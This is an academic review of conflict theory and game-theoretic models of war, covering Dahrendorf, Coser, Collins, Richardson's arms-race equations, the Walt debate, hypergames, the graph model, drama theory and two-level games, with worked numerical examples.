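In the earlier example, war cost state A 0.1 and state B 0.15, so the range of deals that both preferred to war was 0.25 wide. Suppose A's troops burn a village, and B's voters want revenge so much that fighting becomes worth 0.15 more to them. B's net cost of war is now zero, and the range shrinks to 0.1. A second attack with the same effect would eliminate it. The bargaining model doesn't explain why the costs changed or how much further they will change.

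### How a party to a conflict forms

In his 1958 article "Toward a theory of social conflict", Dahrendorf began his account of how conflict groups form with authority. Wherever some people give orders and others have to obey, the first have an interest in keeping the arrangement and the second in changing it. At this stage, the people who share a position are only what he called a quasi-group. Their interests are latent, and many of them may never have thought about them.

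A quasi-group becomes an organised interest group if it has leaders and a set of ideas that expresses its aims, if the authorities leave it some room to organise, and if its members can communicate and recruit. Once both sides have organised, they struggle over whether the existing order should stand. How fierce the struggle becomes depends partly on whether individuals can rise out of their position on their own and whether the two sides have agreed on procedures for settling disputes. The struggle then changes who holds authority, and the new arrangement creates new latent interests.

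The end of the European empires fits this sequence fairly well. Bartos and Wehr (2002), in *Using Conflict Theory*, describe how colonial powers brought a select few from each colony to Europe to be educated. Some went home with ideas about conflict and liberation that they adapted and used against colonial rule, so the empires had in effect trained the leaders that the quasi-group lacked.

An obvious objection is that an observer can attribute a latent interest to anybody and, if the supposed group never acts, say that the interest is still latent. Dahrendorf's best defence is that a researcher can check his conditions before any revolt begins, by finding out whether a government permits parties and unions and whether villages have roads and newspapers. The scope of the theory is a more serious problem. It deals with conflicts between rulers and ruled, such as civil wars, secessions and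 strikes. Two sovereign states have no common authority over them, so in a war between them the theory can explain at most the factions inside each state.

### Outside conflict and inner cohesion

Coser dealt with groups that already exist. *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956) restated Simmel's ideas as sixteen propositions, the best known of which is that conflict with outsiders makes a group more cohesive. Collins, in *Explosive Conflict*, calls this a basic principle of social conflict and adds the reverse, that cohesive groups are better at fighting and more sensitive to threats. The result is a loop in which conflict produces solidarity and solidarity produces more conflict.

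Coser attached conditions that later writers often omit. The members must already think the group worth preserving, and they must see the danger as a threat to the whole group, not just part of it. Otherwise an outside threat can lead to apathy or break the group up. Coser's evidence included research on families in the Great Depression, which found that hardship strengthened families that had been close and broke up those that had not. He also qualified Simmel's view that conflict centralises power, arguing that despotism is most likely when cohesion is too weak to make members cooperate willingly.

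Several of Coser's other propositions are relevant to wars. People who believe they are fighting for a cause rather than for themselves tend to fight more mercilessly. A group that depends on conflict for its unity may look for a new enemy when the old one disappears. In a passage reprinted in *Sociological Theory*, Coser argued that a society with many separate conflicts is less likely to split along a single line, because its members' energies go in many directions.

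Stein (1976), in *Conflict and Cohesion*, reviewed studies from sociology, anthropology, psychology and political science. He concluded that it is easy to find examples of external conflict increasing internal cohesion, but that it does not always do so, because the effect depends on several intervening variables. Coser had said roughly the same. But the argument becomes circular if someone applies Coser's conditions only after the outcome is known, because they can then assume that a country that united under attack had enough cohesion to begin with and that one that fell apart did not.

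Collins (2017), in *Two violent trajectories on the micro-macro continuum*, argues that defeat caused the French army's loss of cohesion in 1940, although France looks like an example of a divided country that collapsed under attack. The army was not demoralised when the Germans first broke through. It lost heart during the next three weeks, as it tried to shift troops and supplies to new positions faster than such a large organisation could manage. To settle such a dispute, historians would need evidence about French morale from before the attack, and most tests of Coser's proposition need the same kind of evidence from before the conflict.

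### From grievance to open conflict

Bartos and Wehr tried to combine the classical theories into a single causal scheme. It starts with incompatible goals, which can arise because two groups want the same scarce resources or because their roles or values clash. Grievances and frustration produce hostility. A group with incompatible goals and a lot of hostility may still do nothing. Open conflict begins mainly when the group also has high solidarity and enough resources, such as money, weapons, organisers or allies.

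Their chapter *Escalation and Deescalation* applies the scheme to the American sit-ins of the 1960s, in which black students and their supporters occupied places that refused to serve them. The two sides' values were directly opposed, since one wanted integration and the other believed in racial separation. The students were frustrated at the slow pace of change. They had strong solidarity, many supporters in the North, and a firm belief that they were right. White segregationists had grievances about the Civil War and its aftermath, and a racial solidarity that cut across their class differences. They had most of the wealth, all of the police power, and a tradition of vigilante violence. Both sides were therefore willing and able to escalate.

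This account seems right but incomplete. Most of what it lists had been true for decades before the sit-ins began, so it explains why a confrontation was possible better than why it came when it did. Bartos and Wehr also apply the scheme to the war in Bosnia, and they assume that the Bosnian war and the civil rights struggle may have had the same fundamental causes. If so, those causes can't explain why one conflict led mostly to non-violent protest and the other to civil war, and the theory of escalation has to account for the difference.

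In that theory, a side's interests, its hostility, and the other side's actions drive it to escalate. The hardest question is whether force provokes the other side or subdues it, and the research is inconclusive, according to the chapter. When American college administrators punished anti-war protesters severely in the 1960s, the conflicts tended to grow, yet highly coercive regimes have less internal conflict than moderately coercive ones. The chapter's explanation is that people have a natural urge to retaliate, which rational calculation can override when the other side is overwhelmingly strong. Weak force therefore provokes retaliation and overpowering force produces submission, though extreme force may backfire in the long run. Fidel Castro used this backlash to win followers by attacking small army units and goading the Cuban government into harsh reprisals. Che Guevara later tried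 the same method against a government that responded with only limited measures, and failed.

A critic could fairly complain that this explains every possible result. If a crackdown works, it was overpowering, and if it fails, it was either too weak or so extreme that it backfired. The chapter gives a government facing a riot no way to tell in advance how much force is enough. Its one claim that evidence could refute is that highly coercive regimes should face less internal conflict than moderately coercive ones.

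### Richardson's equations

Richardson gave escalation an exact form. He began the work while serving with the Friends' Ambulance Unit in the First World War. Let *x* and *y* be the levels of arms of two countries. The rates at which they change are

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The numbers *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The fatigue terms *a* and *b* measure how much the burden of a country's existing arms restrains it from adding more. They are unrelated to the costs of war in the bargaining model. The grievance terms *g* and *h* are positive for a dissatisfied country and negative for a contented one.

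Arms levels stop changing when both right-hand sides equal zero, which happens at *x* = (*bg* + *kh*)/(*ab* − *kl*) and *y* = (*lg* + *ah*)/(*ab* − *kl*). The countries will return to this point after a disturbance only if *ab* is greater than *kl*, meaning that fatigue outweighs reaction.

Suppose *a* = *b* = *g* = *h* = 1. If *k* = *l* = 0.9, then *ab* is 1 and *kl* is 0.81, and arms settle at 1.9/0.19 = 10 for each country. If *k* = *l* = 1.1, then *kl* is 1.21. The formula gives −10, which is not a possible level of arms, and both countries arm without limit. If both start with no arms and time is measured in years, each country's level changes as follows.

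| Years | *k* = *l* = 0.9 | *k* = *l* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 64 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 1,474 |

Richardson's threshold is sharp, unlike the one for repression, but it would be hard to use. After one year the two cases differ by only about a tenth, so ordinary errors in military statistics could hide whether an arms race will level off. Even below the threshold, small changes in *k* and *l* have large effects. Raising both from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the final level to 20, and raising them to 0.99 takes it to 100.

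Two other results are more useful as explanations. The first is that stability depends on the product *kl*, so one country's restraint can offset its neighbour's strong reactions. With *k* = 1.5 and *l* = 0.6, *kl* is 0.9 and arms settle, although at the rather high levels of 25 and 16. The second is that an arms race does not require ill will. If *k* = *l* = 1.1 again but both countries are content, with *g* = *h* = −1, they will both disarm if each starts with arms of 8, but arm without limit if each starts with 12. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* quote Richardson's conclusion that much of what people blame as aggressive intent "is really only defensiveness".

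Richardson tested the equations on the years before the First World War, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. He assumed the alliances had the same reaction and fatigue terms, so that he could add the two equations. The yearly increase in total spending should then form a straight line when plotted against total spending. The total rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £204.8 million, £214.9 million, £238.7 million and £289 million in 1913. The four yearly increases lay very close to a line with a slope of about 0.73, which means that reaction exceeded fatigue and the race was unstable. On this line, the increase was zero when total spending was about £195 million. Richardson took *x* and *y* to mean threats minus cooperation, so he interpreted this figure as the amount of defence spending that goodwill between the alliances could offset. Spending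 in 1909 was already slightly above it, and the excess roughly doubled every year.

The fit is impressive, but it involves only four points. Adding the two sides' spending together also hides who reacted to whom. French and Russian spending rose by £17.2 million between 1911 and 1912, while German and Austrian spending rose by only £6.6 million. The following year, the German and Austrian increase was £28.6 million. This might be a delayed response, but the equations have no delay. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, raises the more general problem that several different processes produce the same growth. Each country might have a domestic arms lobby and ignore the other, or both might be arming against a third. The political scientist Dieter Senghaas thought the action-reaction account highly dubious for a similar reason. His reading of the histories of weapons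 systems suggested that they resulted from national policy rather than from the rival's actions.

Later tests have been mostly disappointing. Researchers have to choose a measure of arms, an exchange rate, a time lag and which other influences to include, and each choice can change the estimates. A test may fail because the measure is bad rather than the theory, and researchers can keep changing their choices until the theory passes. According to Smith, most surveys find limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type. India and Pakistan provided stronger evidence than most cases between 1962 and 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down at about the time both openly became nuclear powers.

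Arms races are also only loosely linked to war. Richardson himself noted that historians mentioned an arms race before only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929. In 1979 Michael Wallace reported that arms races very often ended in war, but other scholars found serious faults in how he selected cases. Most specialists now think arms races are dangerous in some circumstances, but they still disagree about whether the races cause wars or are only a symptom of hostility.

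Modellers have kept revising the equations. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds time lags, because ordering and receiving weapons takes time, and a non-linear term for propaganda. These additions make the model more realistic, but they also make it easier to fit to past data.

### When the parties change during the fight

Kenneth Boulding proposed in 1962 that *x* and *y* could stand for hostility instead of arms. Bartos and Wehr use the equations in a similar way, with *r* for the tendency to reciprocate, *u* for the tendency to de-escalate unilaterally and *h* for hostility, and they give both sides the same values. If *u* is greater than *r*, the severity of the means each side uses approaches *h*/(*u* − *r*). In their example *r* is 0.3, *u* is 0.8 and *h* is 5, so both sides settle at a level of 10. If they start below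 that level, they escalate toward it even though neither side's attitude has changed.

They then make one side aggressive by changing its *u* to −0.1. That side escalates without limit. The other side does too, although its own tendencies are as conciliatory as before, because its wish to reciprocate is enough to make it escalate, at about three-tenths of the aggressor's level. The model also implies that coercion ends completely only if hostility falls to zero. This is probably too strict as advice to peacemakers, since many hostile states don't attack each other, but it suggests that a ceasefire that doesn't reduce hostility will be hard to maintain.

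Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues (2017), in *A critique of the Richardson equations*, tested this broader use of the model on the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea from 1998 to 2000. They used a database that scores each reported act of one country towards another on a scale from −10 to 10. Each country's acts helped to predict the other's, as the reaction term implies. The equations also imply that a country's accumulated hostility affects how much it escalates next, but they found no sign of this before, during or after the war. The fighting came in three large peaks, which matched major campaigns, and the rainy season interrupted it. The model's smooth equations leave out this kind of planning and the effect of weather. They concluded that the model is of limited use for escalation in a war, though it may still suit arms races. One war is a small sample, and press reports are a rough measure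 of hostility, but this was a fairer test than finding examples of retaliation after the event.

Bartos and Wehr can partly answer this, because they expect a long conflict to change *r*, *u* and *h*. People justify their own side's violence and notice only the enemy's. After losing a great deal, they want to protect what they have invested. Radical groups join and add their demands, and specialists in violence take over the leadership. Aims can widen too. An American dispute between the timber industry and the Forest Service began over which areas companies could log. After environmentalists joined, it became about whether companies should cut any trees at all.

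Other feedbacks de-escalate a conflict. Families lose members and savings while profiteers grow rich. Soldiers desert, moderate leaders gain support, and money and ammunition run out. Bartos and Wehr think something like this happened in Kosovo in 1999, where NATO bombed the weaker Serbs constantly until they agreed to withdraw.

This list answers the complaint that conflict theorists treat escalation as endless, but it creates another problem. A bombing raid can raise people's solidarity by angering them and also lower it by exhausting them. Unless the theory specifies which effect is stronger at a given time, it can explain a longer war and a shorter one equally well. Bartos and Wehr say only that escalation tends to come first and exhaustion later. Collins tried to specify the timing more precisely.

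### Collins's loops

In the 2012 paper *C-Escalation and D-Escalation*, Collins described conflict as a set of feedback loops. The C stands for counter-escalation and the D for de-escalation. The first loop is Coser's, and Collins adds an account of how it works. In his account, solidarity comes from interaction rituals, in which people assemble, pay attention to the same thing, and come to share a mood. A successful ritual leaves them attached to the group and its symbols, and more confident. Conflict strengthens every ingredient of the ritual because a threat brings people together, focuses their attention on the enemy, and provokes fear and anger, which are very contagious. Many rituals fail, so Collins does not claim that a leader can produce solidarity at will.

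The next loop involves atrocities. A group that sees an enemy's act as an outrage wants to punish it as a matter of principle. Stories about such acts bring in new supporters, and in the excitement few people care whether a story is true. Some of the atrocities are real, and Collins attributes them to fear. From photographs, videos and other detailed records of fights, he concludes that most people in a violent confrontation are tense and frightened, so they tend to miss and to hit bystanders or their own side. The easiest way to get past the fear is to attack someone who can't fight back. Much violence therefore looks like an atrocity to the victims' side, even when nobody planned one.

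Collins uses an incident from October 2000 to show how differently two sides can see the same act. Off-duty Israeli soldiers drove into the funeral procession of a Palestinian boy whom Israeli troops had killed the day before. The crowd chased them into a building and killed them, and a photograph shows people outside cheering one of the killers. Israelis saw the killings as an atrocity, while the people cheering saw them as justice. Each side then takes the other's failure to see its own guilt as further proof that the other side is evil.

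This polarisation also prolongs the fighting, because each side comes to see itself as strong and the enemy as weak and cowardly, and so expects to win. Conflict theory can therefore explain why two governments with the same evidence might disagree about who would win, a disagreement that Fearon's bargaining model rules out because it assumes states are rational.

The last escalating loop brings in outsiders. Each side looks for allies, presses neutrals to take sides, and gathers money and weapons, so a local fight can become much larger than the original quarrel would justify. Bartos and Wehr left third parties out of their general theory, which is a serious omission for the study of wars. Collins's version is better in this respect.

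De-escalation begins when the feedback loops that drive escalation fail, because the sides run out of resources, people tire of the rituals, or allies leave and open the way for an outside settlement. If neither side is winning, each tends to split into a faction that wants to negotiate and another that wants to fight until victory. The ideals that united people at the start then make a settlement harder, because those who want to keep fighting can call any compromise a betrayal of the dead.

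The effect of a feedback loop depends on its rate. If each atrocity wins over half as many new supporters as the last one, the conflict will level off, but if each wins over twice as many, it will keep growing faster. In *Cycles of Conflict* (2014), the sociologist Kent McClelland found Collins's theory compellingly plausible but objected that it relies heavily on the quantitative idea of positive feedback without a mathematical account of how its variables affect each other. He proposed a computer model as an alternative. His criticism is fair, because without rates the loops suggest what a historian or a mediator should look for but can't be used to forecast how large a conflict will become.

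### The three-month pattern

Collins is more specific about timing. Schneier on Security's *Social Solidarity as an Effect of the 9/11 Terrorist Attacks* (2011) reprints the summary of his study of the United States after September 2001. The study divides the response into four phases. After a few days of shock, people took one to two weeks to settle on standard ways of showing solidarity. Solidarity then stayed high for two to three months, and gradually returned to normal within six to nine months. Part of the evidence came from how many people displayed flags. The displays clustered in local groups, and only a minority of the population took part.

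In *Violence has its own time-zone*, an interview with the sociologist Eddie Hartmann, Collins extends the pattern to conflicts in general. Conflicts tend to be popular for about three months. If neither side has won by then, peace and war factions appear. His other main example is Egypt in 2011. Christians, Muslims and secularists protested together in Cairo, and President Mubarak resigned on the eighteenth day. After seven weeks, Christians and Muslims were demonstrating separately, and men had begun to attack women at the demonstrations.

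American opinion after September 2001 changed at about the speed Collins's theory predicts. Brookings' *America Three Months Later* reported that nearly two in three Americans had at first worried about becoming a victim of terrorism, and that only one in three still did three months later. Its explanation was that people had good grounds to be less afraid, because there had been no second attack on that scale and most of the country was watching events on television. Collins instead attributes the decline to the natural course of an emotion. Both explanations fit this case. A country that suffers repeated attacks would be a better test, because fear should stay high there if people are learning from events, and fade if the emotion is simply running its course.

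Three months is also a short time for a war, since more than half of the civil wars that Powell counted lasted at least five years. Collins answers that conflicts follow one of two courses. When crowds and soldiers confront each other in one central place, one side may lose its nerve and the conflict may end within days, with few deaths. If the fighting spreads across a country, there is no such turning point, and the conflict becomes a war of attrition, especially when outside allies supply weapons. Guerrillas who hide among civilians make the war worse, because the army commits new atrocities while trying to find them. Collins says the war in Ukraine took this second course after Russia failed to win quickly.

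This is plausible, and it suggests that mediators should expect more from a stalemate of several months than from the first weeks, when compromise looks like treason. It also weakens the three-month rule, which can now be used to predict only when enthusiasm will fade, not when the war will end. Collins told Hartmann that researchers have not yet studied these patterns well enough and need more comparisons to find out what makes some conflicts last longer than others.

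### Why a side with foresight would join a spiral

Game theorists have a more basic objection, which is that it is unclear why two governments would retaliate if both can see that retaliation will ruin them. Richardson acknowledged that his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". But cabinets, general staffs and foreign ministries exist largely to think through such decisions. If the theory applies only when they fail to do so, it should at least explain when they fail.

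Conflict theorists reply partly that a side can have good reasons to escalate. Bartos and Wehr call this strategic escalation. A general who learns that the enemy is about to attack may attack first. Leaders whose followers are losing interest may provoke the enemy, hoping its response will revive their followers' anger. These points are sensible, but game theorists already use similar models of first strikes and domestic politics, so the points are not much of an argument for a separate theory.

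Arms races can also occur between governments that understand what they are doing. Smith describes the other common model of arms races, the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each country does better by arming whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if neither armed. Foresight does not help unless the two can make a binding agreement. The economist Michael Intriligator derived equations like Richardson's from the best strategies for two sides in a nuclear war. We therefore cannot tell from rising military budgets whether governments stopped to think.

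The more distinctive reply is that conflict damages foresight. Polarised people underestimate the enemy and treat anyone who points out the likely losses as disloyal. Long and Brecke observe in *Emotive causes of recurrent international conflicts* that many pairs of enemies fight repeatedly, often in ways that are hard to describe as planned by rational decision-makers. They suggest, only as a possibility, that emotional causes could improve on the existing explanations, and they outline a method for checking how reliable such emotional explanations are.

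This is the strongest reply if leaders share the crowd's emotions. But much of Collins's evidence comes from people physically close to violence, such as rioters, soldiers and police officers, and a minister in a quiet office may not react the same way. The minister may only fear the voters, and a game theorist could then treat the voters' anger as another penalty for backing down. To tell these accounts apart, researchers need to know what leaders expected when they chose to retaliate, and whether they would have chosen differently with the same information if the public had been calmer.

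## The charge that game models are too simple and the models built to answer it

Some of the best-known complaints that game theory is too simple for real conflicts came from people who worked on it. Rapoport, a founder of post-war conflict research, argued in *The Use and Misuse of Game Theory* (Scientific American, 1962) that game theory could not solve the problems of human conflict, though he thought it could teach people what they would have to do to solve them rationally.

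Two years later, Morgenstern discussed such criticisms before NATO experts at Toulon. *Game Theory*, a 2023 article by Didier Bazalgette and two co-authors in the French *National Defence Review*, recalls the speech. Academics and military experts mainly complained that the theory was far too simple for something as complex as strategy. The article answers that computers can now handle many more factors, and that Bayesian statistics let a modeller revise estimates as evidence comes in. This deals with only part of the complaint, because a computer can work out what follows from a thousand assumptions but can't determine how much a cabinet would mind backing down.

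In 1975 the economist and game theorist Martin Shubik listed the "peculiarly rationalistic" assumptions behind formal game theory, which Green (2002) quotes in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*. The theory assumes that players calculate accurately with almost no effort, know everything about their environment and perceive it perfectly, and have well-defined goals that don't change during the game. Shubik thought the theory might suit chess, backgammon or a rough model of a market, but found it much harder to imagine it describing a family quarrel or the bargaining over a treaty.

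In 1995 the operational researcher Peter Bennett named four things missing from classic game models. Green lists them as differing perceptions (the sides may not see the same conflict), dynamics (the conflict changes as it goes on), combinatorial complexity (the combinations of choices soon become too many to analyse) and linked issues (one dispute often depends on another).

Many of these objections apply only to particular models. In Fearon's bargaining model, for instance, state A does not know what war would cost state B, so the model does not assume complete information. Not all modellers believe their assumptions literally, either. Kydd, in *International Relations Theory*, which introduces the game-theoretic approach, calls the rationality of states "clearly false, as a descriptive matter", though perhaps close enough in some contexts. An objection to the method itself has to hold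 whichever game the modeller chooses. One such objection is that the modeller must specify the players, their options and their preferences before calculating anything. Another is that the calculation often allows several outcomes.

### Walt and the modellers

The dispute was fiercest at the end of the 1990s. Walt (1999), in *Rigor or Rigor Mortis?*, reviewed recent formal work on security and asked whether it was consistent, original and supported by the evidence. He thought it did well on consistency but badly on originality and evidence. In his view, for example, James Morrow's elaborate model of crisis bargaining mainly showed that crises and wars do not arise without some uncertainty, which other scholars had already said.

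Walt's criticisms of how modellers tested their theories are more damaging. Emerson Niou, Peter Ordeshook and Gregory Rose built a model of the balance of power in which a threatened state can save itself by giving resources to the strongest state until that state controls exactly half of all resources. They applied it to Europe between 1870 and 1914. To match the alliances that actually formed, they had to rule out a Franco-German alliance because of the quarrel over Alsace-Lorraine, and to invoke German mistrust of Russia. War was irrational in their model, so they also needed outside factors to explain 1914. They concluded that Russia had fought a preventive war against Germany, but Walt found no evidence in their book that Russian leaders saw the war that way.

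His other main target was a book by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman, who tried to explain why Turkey used force over Cyprus in 1974 but not in 1967. Greece was a military dictatorship during both confrontations, which did not fit their model, so they argued that the dictatorship faced constraints "more typical of a democracy". In both books, the modellers began with a simple theory and added whatever the case required.

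Several modellers replied in the same journal later that year. Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow, in *Sorting Through the Wealth of Notions*, argued that consistency has to come first, because a theory that contradicts itself implies every conclusion, so no evidence can refute it. One of their examples was Schelling's argument that two nuclear states might each attack for fear that the other was about to. Powell had shown that this depends on the unstated assumption that neither side can end the crisis by giving up what is at stake. If either can, nuclear war happens only by accident. Zagare (1999), in *All Mortis, No Rigor*, also accused Walt of seeming to accept inconsistency.

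Powell, in *The Modeling Enterprise and Security Studies*, compared formal models to an accounting standard because they make an argument easier to inspect. For example, Walt had written that the cost of fighting in one of Powell's models was essentially the same as the offence-defence balance, meaning how much better it is to attack than to wait for an attack. Powell replied with algebra showing that, on this definition, the two are separate. The numbers from the earlier first-strike example illustrate this. Suppose a state wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks and 0.45 if its enemy does, and the cost of war is 0.1. Attacking is worth 0.65 and being attacked is worth 0.35, a difference of 0.3. If the cost rises to 0.2, the two values fall to 0.55 and 0.25, but the difference is still 0.3.

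Walt found systematic tests in about 40 per cent of the formal articles that four leading journals published between 1989 and 1998. He took this as a sign that modellers cared little about evidence, while Powell took it as a sign of the opposite. Powell also pointed out that two of the most influential non-formal works in the field contain no systematic tests. This is a fair defence of the modellers against their rivals, but it doesn't resolve the problem with the Cyprus case, where the model was consistent and the flexibility came from deciding what counted as a democracy.

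### More than one equilibrium

Walt also argued that making models more realistic creates new problems. A modeller who drops the assumption that each side knows everything has to assume something about how the sides learn. The usual choice is Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, but experiments show that people don't revise their beliefs this way. More realistic games also tend to have more equilibria.

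Walt's best example is a 1992 deterrence game by Harrison Wagner, in which a challenger can test a defender twice. In the equilibrium Wagner described, a strong defender always retaliates the first time and a weak one only occasionally does, so retaliation makes the challenger more cautious later. Barry O'Neill found another equilibrium in the same game, in which no defender retaliates the first time and the challenger always challenges again. A government deciding whether to retaliate could therefore find support in the game for either choice.

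Repetition makes the problem worse. Suppose that in an arms race of the Prisoner's Dilemma type, a country gets 4 in a year when it alone arms, 3 when neither country does, 2 when both do and 1 when only its rival does. Suppose also that the contest never ends, that each year counts for a fraction *d* of the year before, and that both countries hold back until either one arms, after which both arm every year. Holding back is then worth 3/(1 − *d*). Breaking the truce is worth 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*), because the country gets 4 once and 2 every year after. Holding back is at least as good if *d* is 1/2 or more. But arming every year is also an equilibrium, so patient and rational states could keep the truce or race for ever.

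Game theorists call the general version of this result the folk theorem. They have tried to reduce the number of equilibria by imposing stricter conditions, such as ruling out threats that a player would not want to carry out. Walt objects that the prediction then depends on which conditions the modeller chooses. Some scholars instead use culture, ideas or institutions to explain why the players settle on one equilibrium, but in his view the explanation then comes from those outside factors, and the game only helps to present it. This slightly overstates the problem, since a game can still exclude some outcomes. Conflict theorists might help explain why the players settle on one of the equilibria that remain.

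### When the two sides see different games

Bennett proposed hypergames in 1977 to deal with misperception. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) defines a hypergame as a set of players together with the game each one perceives. These games differ, so at least one player is mistaken about what is being played. A player can be wrong about who else is involved, what they can do or how they rank the outcomes.

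The game of Chicken can illustrate this. As before, each state gets 4 by standing firm while the other yields, 3 if both yield and 2 by yielding alone. State A values a clash at 1 and thinks B does too, but B values it at 2.5. A moves first and B sees the move. A stands firm, expecting to get 4 because it thinks B would rather yield than clash. But B prefers a clash to yielding alone, so it stands firm too and they clash.

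A gets 1 and B gets 2.5. If A had understood B, it would have known that B would stand firm whatever happened, and it would have yielded. A would then have got 2 and B 4, so A's mistake hurts both sides. B would have gained by correcting the mistake but, as in Fearon's model, words alone might not have convinced A.

Ordinary game theory can describe a similar collision. In John Harsanyi's games of incomplete information, A can assign a probability *q* to the possibility that B prefers a clash to backing down. Standing firm is then worth 4(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 4 − 3*q*, and yielding is worth 2, so A stands firm if *q* is below 2/3. If *q* is 0.3, A knowingly accepts a 30 per cent risk of a clash, whereas in the hypergame A doesn't think it is taking any risk. To choose between the two explanations, a historian can look for evidence that leaders had considered the danger. The difference also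 affects learning, because Bayes's rule can never raise a probability that starts at zero.

Hypergames are most useful when one side has not thought of an option. Trencsenyi and colleagues illustrate this with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which one player doesn't know that scissors exists. Paper then looks unbeatable to that player, and an opponent who knows about scissors can win every time. They compare this to Bennett and Malcolm Dando's 1979 hypergame of the fall of France, in which the French command's picture of the war left out the German thrust through the Ardennes. The sides can even disagree about who the players are. Bennett's *Modelling complex conflicts* (1991) cites an example of leaders who see world events in terms of religious groups and must deal with others who think in terms of nations or classes.

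Hypergames still have the problem of multiple equilibria. The survey defines a hypergame equilibrium as a set of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium in every player's own version of the game. If A and B move at the same time and B knows A's payoffs, the only such equilibrium is for A to yield and B to stand firm. The collision is not an equilibrium, so to explain it the modeller also needs a reason for A to expect victory, such as the order of moves.

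### When outcomes can only be ranked

The mixed equilibrium in Chicken depends on exactly how bad a clash would be, which nobody can measure for a nuclear war. Niall Fraser and Keith Hipel developed a method in 1984 that does not require such measurements. Ille (2013), in *The Theory of Conflict Analysis*, explains that the analyst needs to know only which of any two outcomes a player prefers. The preferences may even be circular, so that a player prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

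The graph model for conflict resolution, which Hipel developed with Marc Kilgour and Liping Fang, is closely related. *State Definition for Conflict Analysis with Four-valued Logic* (Kato, 2022) lists its components as the parties, the possible states of the conflict (situations, not countries), the moves between states that each party can make alone, and each party's ranking of the states. The model can include irreversible moves, which matter in many real disputes. In a pollution conflict at Elmira, Ontario, the environment ministry could modify its clean-up order. The chemical firm Uniroyal could delay, accept the order or abandon its plant, and the local government could insist on the original order. These five yes-or-no choices give 32 combinations, but analysts reduced them to nine feasible states, partly because the other choices matter little once the firm has left. This pruning is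 a practical answer to Bennett's point about combinatorial complexity, though it relies on the analyst's judgement of what is feasible.

The graph model also differs from ordinary game theory in using stability tests that allow for countermoves, alongside Nash's test. A state of the conflict passes the *general metarational* test for a party if, after any improving move by that party, the others could respond in a way that leaves it no better off than at the start. The *symmetric metarational* test adds that the party must not be able to escape this response by moving again. The *sequential* test requires the response to be credible, meaning that those who make it would gain from it. A state is an equilibrium under a given test if it passes that test for every party.

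The following table applies these tests to mutual restraint in Chicken and in a single year of the arms race above.

| Test | Both yield in Chicken | Neither arms in the arms race |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | Unstable | Unstable |
| General metarational | Stable | Stable |
| Symmetric metarational | Stable | Stable |
| Sequential | Unstable | Stable |

In the arms race, a country that arms first can expect its rival to arm too, because arming raises the rival's payoff from 1 to 2. The first country then gets 2, which is less than the 3 it had before. The rival's response is credible and may deter the first country from arming. In Chicken, B could answer A's firmness by standing firm too, which would leave A with 1, but it would also reduce B's own payoff from 2 to 1, so A might doubt that B would do it.

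This gives another possible explanation of the Cuban missile crisis. Brams changed the American ranking of outcomes, but an analyst using the graph model could keep the Chicken ranking and argue that each side feared a ruinous response. Both explanations fit the outcome, so only evidence about what the leaders wanted and feared can distinguish them. Ille presents the larger number of equilibria as an advantage, because people sometimes cooperate when the Nash equilibrium predicts they won't. It is also a disadvantage for prediction, because the model rules out fewer outcomes.

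With only a ranking of outcomes, an analyst also can't work out whether a government should accept a 1 per cent or a 10 per cent chance of war to get its way. Models of Schelling's "threats that leave something to chance" therefore still need numerical values for the outcomes.

### When the conflict changes what people want

Nigel Howard, whose earlier work Fraser and Hipel had built on, moved further from ordinary game theory in 1994 with what he called drama theory. Green describes it as an attempt to include emotion in the analysis of conflict. In 1980 Schelling had been disappointed that game theory had not turned towards applications, but he had named Howard and Shubik among the exceptions.

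In Howard's theory, each party takes a position, which is the outcome it wants everyone to accept, and states what it will do if the others refuse. A party faces a dilemma if the others have reason to doubt its threat or its promise. The dilemma creates emotional pressure, and the parties look for arguments that justify a change. They may come to want different things, find new options or give up their positions, so the game they resolve may not be the one they started with.

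In Chicken, suppose A demands that B yield and threatens to stand firm otherwise. The threat is weak because A prefers yielding to a clash. If A's leaders become angry and persuade themselves that their honour is at stake, a clash might be worth 2.5 to them instead of 1. They would then rather fight than yield, so B has to take the threat seriously. Friendlier feelings can help both sides keep a promise to yield, which each could otherwise gain by breaking. If shame at cheating a partner makes victory worth only 2.8 to each, neither has a reason to break the promise, so mutual yielding becomes a Nash equilibrium.

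This comes closer than any other model here to what conflict theorists say about fighting. It can explain why a leader's anger might be useful in a negotiation as well as dangerous. But the same dilemma could lead A to become angry and fight, or to decide that the island was never worth much and give it up. Drama theory identifies where the parties are under pressure to change, which could help a mediator, but it doesn't seem to predict what they will do. When Bennett and a colleague tested some of its hypotheses in 1996, they had people act out the conflict to see what would happen.

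### When leaders need support at home

Treating a state as a unitary actor is perhaps the most obvious simplification in models of war. Robert Putnam addressed it in a 1988 article on diplomacy and domestic politics with the two-level game, in which leaders bargain with each other at one level and with their own parliaments, parties and interest groups at the other. Putnam used the term "win-set" for all the international agreements that would win enough support at home. A deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

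In the earlier bargaining example, both governments preferred any share for A between 0.5 and 0.75 to war. Suppose A's parliament will ratify a deal only if A gets at least 0.65, and B's parliament will reject any deal that gives A more than 0.7. The governments can now agree only on a share between 0.65 and 0.7. A's demanding parliament has raised the worst deal A might have to accept from 0.5 to 0.65. But if B's parliament refuses to give A more than 0.6, no deal can pass in both countries, even though the governments could have agreed on their own. A demanding legislature can therefore get its negotiator a better deal or make a deal impossible. Each leader also has a reason to exaggerate the opposition at home, and its true strength is another form of private information.

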